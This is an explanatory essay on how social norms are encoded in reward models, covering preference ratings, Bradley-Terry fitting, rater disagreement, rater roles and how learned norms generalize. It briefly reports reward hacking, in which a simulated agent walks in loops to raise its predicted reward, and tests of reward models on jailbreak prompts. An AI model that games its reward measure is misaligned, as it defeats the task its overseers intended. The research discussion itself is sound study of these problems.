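# Encoding social norms in reward models: written values and learned preference ratings

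## What is a reward model, and where can a social norm enter it?

A reward model gives numerical scores to an AI system's outputs. Developers usually build one from a language model (a program trained to predict text) and use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which produces the outputs. For a chatbot, the reward model takes in a user's request and a candidate answer and returns one number. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores cover accuracy, but they also shape how the chatbot treats people, such as whether it helps a user mislead a colleague or how bluntly it corrects someone who is grieving. Most communities have shared expectations about what people should do in such situations, and those expectations are social norms.

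A norm can enter the scores in two ways. Developers can collect people's judgments of many outputs and fit the reward model to them. Any norm the fitted model reflects is then a learned norm, which exists only as a pattern in the scores. Developers can also state the norm as a rule, a criterion or a named dimension that people can read and edit, which makes it a written norm. Many systems combine the two, so calling a system's norms "explicit" is not very informative without specifying the stage at which they are explicit.

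### Training from preference ratings

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: a policy acts, receives a reward, and shifts toward whatever earned more of it. It works well when someone can write the reward as a formula, such as the points in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks where that is hard, such as getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces a robot that satisfies the formula without doing what people wanted. Demonstrating the task is also difficult if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. People can still judge whether an attempt is good, so the researchers based the reward on those judgments.

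Their system ran three processes at once. In the first, the policy acted in a simulated environment, and a standard algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, a person viewed pairs of clips from these runs, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, called them equal or declined to compare them. The third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the algorithm used the new scores to keep training the policy.

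Contractors who had read a sentence or two about each task answered a typical query in three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although the policy had no access to the true reward. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious formula for the reward. Results on Atari games were more uneven, and in Qbert the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level.

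When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced endless rallies. A reward model's scores are reliable mainly for the kinds of output that raters have judged, and training keeps changing what the policy produces.

Developers of language models adopted the scheme. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, summarize it as fitting a reward model to the pooled choices of many crowdworkers and then optimizing the language model against that reward model. Each choice comes from an annotator, either a person or another language model, who compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the method, Lambert gives the example of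 a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short wavelengths, while the other is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere.

To fit the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer, the head, which converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. They then train the policy to maximize

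$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the score and $\pi$ the policy. The second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, normally the model this stage of training started from, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Lambert and colleagues call the reward model an optimization target rather than an accurate representation of human values. The formula supports this description, because the raters' judgments enter it only through $r$.

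### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices, while the policy needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win about 73 out of 100 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

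Fitting runs the formula backwards. The choices are already there, and developers adjust the reward model until its scores make those choices probable. The loss, meaning the quantity that training reduces, is for each pair

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the rater chose A in the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would be $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training would push the gap between the two scores 2.7 times as strongly in the opposite direction.

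Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 also predict 73 percent, so the scale has no zero point at which answers stop being acceptable. The gap reflects how often raters prefer one answer, whatever their reasons. If 90 in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 2.2. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had already modified it by assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate no matter how obvious the better clip is. That correction lowers the 73 percent prediction to 71 percent and caps predictions at 95 percent, however large the gap.

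A preference rating can be a choice between outputs or a score for a single output. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes the common formats. A rater may score one answer from 1 to 5, or compare two answers on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Both formats record a single integer, which in the second describes the pair. Developers can turn scores for single answers into pairs, for instance by matching the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

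Developers usually train reward models on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. In their tests with simulated feedback, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

Comparisons lose some information about how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Even when raters have used an eight-point scale, developers have typically kept only which answer won. For Llama 2, Meta kept some of the information about strength by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so that an answer marked 5 had to score well above one marked 2. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements. The word "chosen" means only that an answer beat the alternative on the screen. Both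 answers may be wrong, or both may breach the same norm.

### Preference, value and norm

Calling such data "preferences" does not specify what the raters are expressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it is attributed to someone, unlike the claim that X is better than Y, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, unlike the claim that X is good.

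A value is broader. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs, bound up with feeling, about desirable goals; people use them as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events, and rank them by importance. Benevolence, security and achievement are among the ten on his list. Values hold across situations, and Schwartz separates them on this ground from norms, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. (Reinforcement learning has its own use of the word. There a "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, complains that papers on human feedback do not always keep the two senses apart.)

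The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes norms as resting on shared expectations about what people should or should not do in a given type of social situation. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory, which the entry presents, people follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and also expect others to think it ought to be followed. A common behavior like brushing one's teeth in the morning is therefore not a social norm, because most people would do it whatever they expected of their neighbors. People's private convictions don't establish a norm either, since they can differ from what people expect of one another. In one survey that the entry cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

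A queue illustrates the difference between a preference, a value and a norm. Suppose a woman in line at a deli is late for a train but waits her turn. Her wish to walk straight to the counter is a preference. Her commitment to treating people as equals, at work and at home as much as in shops, is a value. Her belief that nobody should jump this queue, which she assumes everyone else in line shares, is a norm.

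Such norms reflect more than each person's interest in being served sooner. In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) presented line-cutting scenarios to fans waiting overnight for good places at a concert. The scenarios upset the fans even when the intruder cut in behind them and so didn't affect their own place in line.

This description of the woman is open to an objection. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) treats a preference in economics as a total evaluation that includes everything the person thinks relevant. In that sense, her preference already takes the norm into account, and she prefers to wait. The example depends on the narrower, everyday sense of what someone would like. A rater who picks one answer over another could be reporting a liking, an overall verdict or a view of what the community would accept, and the recorded choice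 looks the same in each case. The wording of the question can steer the rater toward one of these, which is one reason instructions to raters matter.

Even a norm this familiar is hard to state in full. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied how 301 people judged line-cutting at a deli, a bathroom and an airport. They point out that a customer who has dropped a spoon can probably fetch a new one without queuing again. Someone who wants a glass of tap water can usually go to the front, but someone who wants a soda cannot, though the delay might be just as long. The researchers conclude from cases like these that a written rule in an AI system errs when it is too general for an unusual case, and that a system taught by examples errs when the exception looks very different from anything in its training set.

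### Four places to make a norm explicit

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to handle its appointments. The clinic sees patients in order of arrival unless a case is urgent, and does not want the chatbot to help anyone fake an emergency. The chatbot's developers could write down that norm at four points.

| Where the norm is explicit | What the developers write | What a later change requires |
|---|---|---|
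| Instructions or labels | Guidance that raters follow when they judge answers | New ratings, a refitted reward model and a retrained policy |
| The reward | A criterion with its own score and weight | A retrained policy |
| The training objective | An extra term beside the reward | A retrained policy |
| Time of use | Text supplied along with the user's request | New text |

Instructions to raters can be long. Lambert describes intricate documents, agreed between the buyer and the seller of the data, that set out priorities and corner cases. If a language model does the rating, it can work from a constitution, a document of principles for the AI system's behavior. Either way, the reward model trains on the resulting choices. People can still read the norm in the instructions, but the reward model learns it from the raters' choices, including those where they misread or ignored the instructions.

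Putting the norm into the reward avoids that detour. The developers might compute

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_{\text{learned}}(x,y) + w \cdot n(x,y)$$

where $n$ is 1 if the answer respects the queue and 0 if it does not, and $w$ says how much that counts. A rubric, a list of separately scored criteria, extends the idea to many norms. Anyone can read $w$ and change it. Something still has to work out $n$ for each answer, though, and if that something is a model trained on examples, part of the norm is learned after all.

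The 2017 robotics experiments include both arrangements, applied to posture. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot called Ant was "standing upright". The task's standard reward formula already had a hand-made bonus for staying upright. Training on the human choices clearly beat training on simulated choices that followed the formula, apparently because the instruction guided learning better than the bonus. This was a single run with human raters, on a trait anyone can check at a glance, so it provides little evidence about fairness or tact. But it does show that the same requirement can have different effects depending on where developers put it.

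A third option is to add the norm to the objective for language models given earlier, as a term separate from the reward, like the drift penalty $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$. Developers can add a term such as $-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]$, where $c$ measures how badly an answer breaches the norm and $\lambda$ is its weight. The drift penalty itself doesn't encode a norm, because it holds the policy close to the reference model, whatever that model's habits are. When $c$ depends on one answer at a time, adding the term is mathematically the same as subtracting $\lambda c$ from the reward, so keeping it separate makes little difference. The separation matters when the term concerns something that no single answer reveals, such as the rate of breaches across all users, or when developers add it to the loss that fits the reward model.

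The last option is to state the norm in a system message, without changing the training. A system message is background text that the operator gives a chatbot before the user's request. Lambert's example tells the chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. The clinic could put its queue rule in the system message and revise it the next morning. How well this works depends on how reliably earlier training has made the policy follow such messages, and that training probably used its own reward model.

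A written norm is still open to interpretation at all four points. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons, verbal instructions and even hand-written reward formulas as evidence about the reward a person intends. On their account, the developers chose the clinic's $n$ from the formulas they could have written, and it may miss the dropped spoon as easily as a rating would.

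### The other meaning of "implicit"

Machine-learning papers also speak of explicit and implicit reward models, and they mean something else. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the definitions. An explicit reward model has the separate scoring head described above. An implicit one has no head, and its score comes from the probabilities that the policy itself assigns to an answer:

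$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

An answer scores well if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 1, an answer that has become twice as probable scores $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

The idea comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on choices without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective given earlier is

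$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives the logarithm above plus a term, $\beta \ln Z(x)$, that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it drops out of the score difference, which is all the Bradley-Terry model uses. Developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the loss and skip the separate reward model.

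The two designs behave differently even when they start from the same language model and use the same choices and loss. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on one dataset with six language models. The implicit models depended more on exact wording and were less robust when the test answers were paraphrases or translations, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code.

A reward can be explicit or implicit whether or not anyone wrote a norm down. If a team fits a scoring head to the choices alone of raters who had no guidance about queues or anything else, it has an explicit reward model whose norms are all learned. Another team might give its raters ten pages of instructions on how to treat people, then train the policy directly on their choices. That team's reward is implicit even though its norms are written in the instructions.

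## What do preference ratings leave out about a norm?

A rater who picks one chatbot answer over another usually has a reason. The rejected answer may have been rude or wrong, or it may have helped somebody jump a queue. The training data contains only the pick, so the reward model has to predict her choices without her reasons. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that this makes preferences a poor stand-in for values and norms. Part of their argument is about what a preference is, and the rest is about how much anyone can statistically recover about a norm from a large set of choices.

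### Choices without reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the philosophical argument. It calls the usual approach "preferentist" because that approach takes people's preferences to represent their values adequately and then tries to satisfy those preferences. Its main objection is that preference is a thin concept. A thin concept, such as "better", only evaluates, while a thick concept, such as honesty or cruelty, also describes. Calling a reply honest praises it and describes how it relates to the truth, whereas preferring it only ranks it above another reply.

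The missing description matters when the system is applied to a new case. Suppose a rater rejects an answer that helps a patient fake an emergency to be seen sooner at a clinic. She may object to the lie, in which case she would probably also reject an answer that helps the patient invent an excuse for missing a dinner. Or she may object to the harm to the people already waiting. Then the dinner excuse might not bother her, but a truthful demand to be seen first, with no medical need, would. Her recorded choice fits both explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a model without those reasons is unlikely to extend the preferences to new options in ways people would endorse.

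In a hypothetical case from the same paper, developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Because of that wording, the answers are a fair guide to what users would enjoy but a poor guide to what they would say after thinking about the law and the story writers' interests.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a similar argument against preference models of every kind, from utility functions in economics to reward models. (They also criticize values written as plain text, and propose structured "thick models of value" in place of both.) They point out that people choose on impulse, from addiction or because of a passing fad, as well as because they value something. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships makes the same choices whether the motive is ambition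 or pressure from other people. Economists have tried to clean such data, for example by discarding choices made while addicted or estimating what people would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must first decide which conditions distort a choice and how much information is enough, and that preferences alone cannot settle either question.

They also object that a ranking cannot record its justification. One community may rank free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because abuse injures people's dignity. People can argue about these positions and revise them, but in preference data they look like a difference in taste. A society's rejection of slavery would likewise appear only as a change in rankings, with nothing to mark it as an improvement.

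How much this matters depends on the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single learned score can work in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade off one consideration against another, but a general-purpose chatbot is not limited to one such setting.

Norms are also difficult to model as preferences because people often follow them for reasons other than their own benefit. When an audience applauds at the end of a performance, a modeler who works only with preferences can assume that each listener gets some private satisfaction or later advantage from clapping. Edelman and colleagues think neither explanation fits well, since applause is just how people express appreciation in that setting. They add that people often decide what to do by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, rather than by calculating their own payoff.

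Defenders of preference models have a good reply, which Edelman and colleagues partly concede: a rich enough utility function can represent norm-following. Take the woman in the deli line from the previous section. Her utility might be

$$u = t - k \cdot q \cdot e$$

where $t$ is the value of any time she saves, $q$ is 1 if she cuts in, and $e$ is 1 if she believes the others in line expect people to wait their turn. If $k$ is larger than $t$, she waits in an ordinary line but walks straight to the counter where nobody expects a line. That is close to the conditional kind of norm that Bicchieri describes, and the formula needs nothing beyond standard utility theory.

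The formula needs $e$, though, and a reward model has access to the woman's belief only if the prompt mentions it. Also, a modeler who allows any utility function can represent almost any norm, and for that reason cannot tell from a person's choices which norm that person follows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that explains the purchases gives apples a higher value than oranges. Another gives a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both fit perfectly, but the second is useless for predicting what the person will buy next.

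### A norm that the ratings cannot identify

The problem does not require exotic utility functions. Suppose the clinic's reward model scores an answer with

$$r = a \cdot \text{polite} + b \cdot \text{compliant}$$

where "polite" is 1 for a courteous answer and 0 for a blunt one, and "compliant" is 1 if the answer respects the clinic's queue and 0 if it does not. Suppose also that in every training pair one answer is polite and compliant while the other is blunt and breaks the rule. The first scores $a + b$, the second scores 0, and the gap is $a + b$. If raters choose the first answer 88 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when $a + b = 2$. The data contain no information about how to divide the 2.

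The division determines which answer scores higher when a courteous answer helps a patient jump the queue and a curt one refuses. The courteous answer now scores $a$ and the curt one scores $b$, a gap of $a - b$.

| Weights $(a, b)$ | Chance that the polite, compliant answer wins in training | Chance that a polite violation beats a blunt but compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
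| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A million more ratings of the same kind would estimate the sum $a + b$ more precisely but would not show how it divides between $a$ and $b$. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal the problem either, because all three models make the same predictions on them. In this simple model, the two features always change together, so each step of ordinary gradient training moves $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. The difference $a - b$, which decides the new case, therefore keeps its starting value whatever the ratings are.

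In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe the general problem in terms of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to study what would happen if one thing changed and the rest stayed fixed. To answer such questions about unseen texts, they assume, among other things, that every combination of the relevant features can occur in the data. Nobody can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and separating the effects of strongly but imperfectly correlated ones takes a lot of data. They give the example of work-related prompts, which tend to produce formal answers, so topic and tone are correlated.

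In the clinic's case, the precision of the prediction depends on the number of pairs that set a polite violation against a blunt, compliant answer, and hardly at all on the size of the rest of the dataset. If the true weights are equal and a dataset contains only ten such pairs, a conventional 95 percent margin of error puts the predicted probability anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. A thousand such pairs would narrow that range to between 0.47 and 0.53.

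The clinic could separate $a$ from $b$ by showing raters a polite and a blunt version of the same compliant answer. The gap between the two versions is just $a$, so if raters choose the polite one 73 percent of the time, $a$ is 1 and $b$ must also be 1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted comparisons of this kind over data that developers collect opportunistically. This is a strong reply to the claim that ratings can never separate one reason from another.

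Learning a norm from comparisons works for reasons that somebody has already thought of. Edelman and colleagues observe that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so anyone who elicits preferences must choose a tiny fraction of them, and choosing well takes an idea of what values are. To find out whether a person values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about telling the truth when it is unkind or keeping a promise under pressure, and has to know beforehand that these questions bear on integrity. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 with ten yes-or-no features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a feature's effect usually depends on the prompt. For example, the right degree of conciseness differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing. Norms depend on the situation by definition, so a clinic that wanted to learn its queue norm purely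 from ratings would still benefit from a written list of things that might matter.

### When raters follow different norms

Developers pool ratings from many people, who don't all agree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rating but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she was following.

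One paper opens with the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users come from high-income families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth +20 to each of the others. On average, including it is worth 3.2 points per user. But 80 of every 100 ratings favor leaving it out, and because each rating counts equally however much is at stake for the user, the best-fitting reward model scores the answer without it about 1.4 points higher.

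When there are more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that unlimited ratings of randomly drawn pairs lead the fitted scores to rank answers by their Borda count. In this setting, an answer's Borda count, a measure taken from voting, amounts to its average chance of beating the others.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to say to a friend whose novel is bad. The candidate answers are frank criticism, softened criticism and false praise. Sixty percent of raters follow a norm of candor and rank them in that order. The other 40 percent follow a norm of sparing people's feelings and rank softened criticism first, false praise second and frank criticism last.

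| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | 60% against softened, 60% against false praise | 60% |
| Softened criticism | 40% against frank, 100% against false praise | 70% |
| False praise | 40% against frank, 0% against softened | 20% |

Softened criticism gets the highest score, although most raters prefer frank criticism to it. The Bradley-Terry model that best fits these ratings predicts that frank criticism will beat softened criticism about 42 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 60 percent. The compromise may be sensible, but neither group holds it as a norm and nobody decided on it. If the developers had not included false praise as a third answer, frank criticism would have won.

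Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand this can exploit it. If the candor group misreports its preferences by rating false praise above softened criticism, the averages become 60 percent for frank criticism, 50 for false praise and 40 for softened criticism, so the group's preferred response, frank criticism, ranks first.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. The same authors show that if its effects behave like random noise spread equally over all the answers, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average value to raters. Differences between norms rarely behave this way, because they affect some answers much more than others. The authors also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, so a better fitting procedure would not fully solve the problem.

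Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect in real data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had published a set of comparisons in which raters judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 25 percent for the combined model and 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness ratings. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful of two ordinary answers.

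Their partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. The range is wide where raters seem to have applied conflicting standards, and developers can use the low end as the reward. In one version, this reduced the 25 percent figure to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The method detects a conflict without any record of which instructions a rater had, but it does not identify the conflicting standards.

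Some disagreements do not fit any single set of scores. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Each result requires a score gap of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, but the gaps around a circle must add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a case like this to show that a more detailed reward model can be worse in one respect. A crude model misses the circle because it treats some answers as identical. A finer model that distinguishes them fits many comparisons better but has more contradictions to average away. In their tests on real preference data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Jokes and sushi are matters of taste, so the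 tests do not show how often norms conflict in circles.

The form of a reward model can prevent it from learning even a norm that every rater shares, which should be the easiest case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. They construct six options and two groups of voters, and show that standard fitting can rank one option above another even though every voter prefers the second. A true Borda count would never do this, because an option that everyone prefers to another does at least as well against every third option. The failure comes from requiring the scores to be a weighted sum, and a flexible language model is much less constrained.

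### Can a rating settle what the norm is?

Disagreement among raters may be an error, a finding or a dispute, depending on why the developers asked for their ratings. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters and argues that developers seldom say which one they intend. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, so that their decision counts because of who they are, much as a legislature's does.

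| Role | What disagreement among raters means | Whether ratings can settle a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designer | Some raters have misjudged what the designer wants | No, because the designer can overrule them |
| Evidence about a fact | Some raters are probably mistaken | No, because the fact does not depend on them |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided | They can show which norm people hold, but they do not create it |
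| Authority | The group needs a fair way to decide | Yes, for this system and within limits |

Coyne sees raters standing in for the designers in OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they mostly avoided hiring raters who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. That screening fits the raters' role as stand-ins, but it would make no sense as a way to learn a community's norms, because it removes the people whose norms differ. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence.

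The distinction between evidence about a fact and evidence about a community matters especially for social norms, because a norm rests on what people expect of one another. The landlords in the previous section's survey misjudged one another badly. A rater who answers "Is this offensive?" may be giving a personal reaction. Coyne suggests asking, for example, whether most people would find the output offensive, which is closer to asking about a shared expectation. Developers should then feed the percentage of raters who said yes into the reward model, because a majority verdict would hide the division they were trying to measure.

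Ratings could create a norm only if the raters act as an authority. For that, they must be a random or representative sample of the people the system affects, and the developer must agree to be bound by their ratings. An ordinary pool of contractors meets neither condition. Coyne also warns of what might be called "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while controlling what they may say.

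Instructions often don't specify the role in which raters should judge. OpenAI asked its raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, her own convictions or her community's standards. If raters interpret it differently, their role becomes hidden context of the kind that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, and the reward model averages over answers to different questions.

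Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into parts and matching each part to one of three roles. The designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Whether repeating a crude word from a song is offensive depends on community standards, and people with relevant knowledge should judge whether a medication dose is correct. Coyne thinks a representative body should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election or declines to answer, even though the election had a factual winner. Splitting the task costs more than collecting a single pool of ratings, and someone still has to decide how much each part counts when they conflict. Coyne applies the same three roles to that decision, which is consistent but leaves open who should make it.

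### How often do researchers say what they mean by values?

Developers' silence about the role of raters appears to be part of a wider habit. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent of the papers, while 9 percent based values on principles, and 87 percent used some form of utility maximization. In 91 percent, the researchers did not refer to a specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

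The selection of papers partly explains why preferences dominated. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, including the 2017 robotics and Atari study by Christiano and colleagues and the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They then sorted these by citations and kept the ones that dealt seriously with value alignment. All four starting papers concern training on human feedback or comparisons, so the focus on preferences is unsurprising. The sample fairly represents influential work in that tradition up to 2024, but it is a weaker guide to work on written principles since then.

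The figures also vary in reliability. Two of the authors read each paper. They agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles. They agreed 75 percent of the time on whether it defined values at all, and their average kappa was 0.22. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.) Another finding is that 66 percent of the papers described values thinly and only 3 percent thickly, but the readers agreed on that question 53 percent of the time. The headline figure of 79 percent is therefore best read as "most", and the split between thin and thick is best treated as an impression.

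A paper can also describe a sensible method badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, despite their criticism, argue that much of what researchers call alignment with preferences is really alignment with norms. Raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than report what they would like for themselves, and a model can learn an approximation of that standard from their choices. On this account, the mistake is treating the preferences as the target.

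The best argument for ratings is that people can apply norms they could not have written down. Coyne quotes Anthropic's researchers on using human feedback for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Few people asked to write the rules of a deli line would mention the customer who has dropped a spoon and needs a new one, but most would recognize the exception when they saw it. A rater who approves an answer that lets this customer go straight to the counter puts the exception into the data, but not the reason for it. The reward model might learn that replacing a spoon is not really a new turn in the line, or it might learn that short interruptions are fine. Telling the two apart would take another comparison, in which a customer wants something new that is just as quick to serve.

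## Do norms learned from ratings carry over to new situations?

During training, a reward model scores far more answers than raters judged, many of them about situations the ratings don't cover. A learned norm is of little use unless it carries over to those situations. Sometimes it does, and a small simulation helps explain when.

### A learned norm that carries over

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models a child who learns from a caregiver and must later manage alone. The child is a reinforcement-learning agent on a five-by-five grid with one green square and three blocks in the way. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward. The caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches the green square, which is its only way to gain points. After 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps each, the caregiver leaves. An ordinary agent soon stops going to the green square, because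 it still loses points by moving and can no longer gain any.

A second agent also trained a small neural network to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the action. After the caregiver left, the agent used the predicted reward in place of the real one and kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. The researchers also trained it with one block, removed the caregiver and moved it to harder grids with five blocks. There it kept learning from its own predictions and did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of an agent that still had a caregiver. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached a goal, which could happen only if the agent moved a boulder out of that player's path. The agent kept helping in new grids after the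 caregiver left.

The predictions carry over because predicting the reward is easier than earning it. The agent needs a new route in a five-block grid, but the network only has to recognize when the agent reaches the green square, which looks the same however many blocks there are. The caregiver also never makes a mistake, and since the layout changes at random, nothing else on the grid reliably predicts the reward. These conditions rarely hold for ratings of chatbot answers.

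The learned reward can fail even here. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted reward rose while it reached the green square less often, and in one example it walked in loops. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the measure. More feedback would fix that failure, but not another that the researchers describe without simulating. A caregiver might reward the helper at the moment it moves the boulder, and the agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal rather than a means of helping. The clinic's raters could make the same mistake by rewarding a chatbot for asking whether a case is urgent, since asking serves the queue norm only if the answer affects who goes first.

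### Familiar norms in unfamiliar stories

Norms in ordinary language are harder to recognize than a green square. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether reward models apply such norms, using a dataset called Moral Stories. Each story has a norm, a situation, a person's intention and two possible endings, one that follows the norm and one that breaks it. In one story, the norm is to use only your own toothbrush. Jerry is late for work and cannot find his, so he either buys a new one or uses his partner's. The researchers gave the reward models the situation, the intention and an ending, but not the norm.

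Five well-regarded reward models scored the norm-following ending higher in 88 to 95 percent of 1,000 pairs of story endings, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The stories cover many norms, so this is good evidence that reward models can favor norm-following behavior without a reminder of the rule.

The endings make the test easier than it sounds because they include consequences. A coworker compliments Jerry's teeth when he buys a toothbrush, but his partner ends the relationship and throws him out when he borrows hers. A model that simply favored happy endings would get this pair right. The test also doesn't show where the norm came from, because the base models had probably been trained on plenty of text about toothbrushes before anyone rated an answer.

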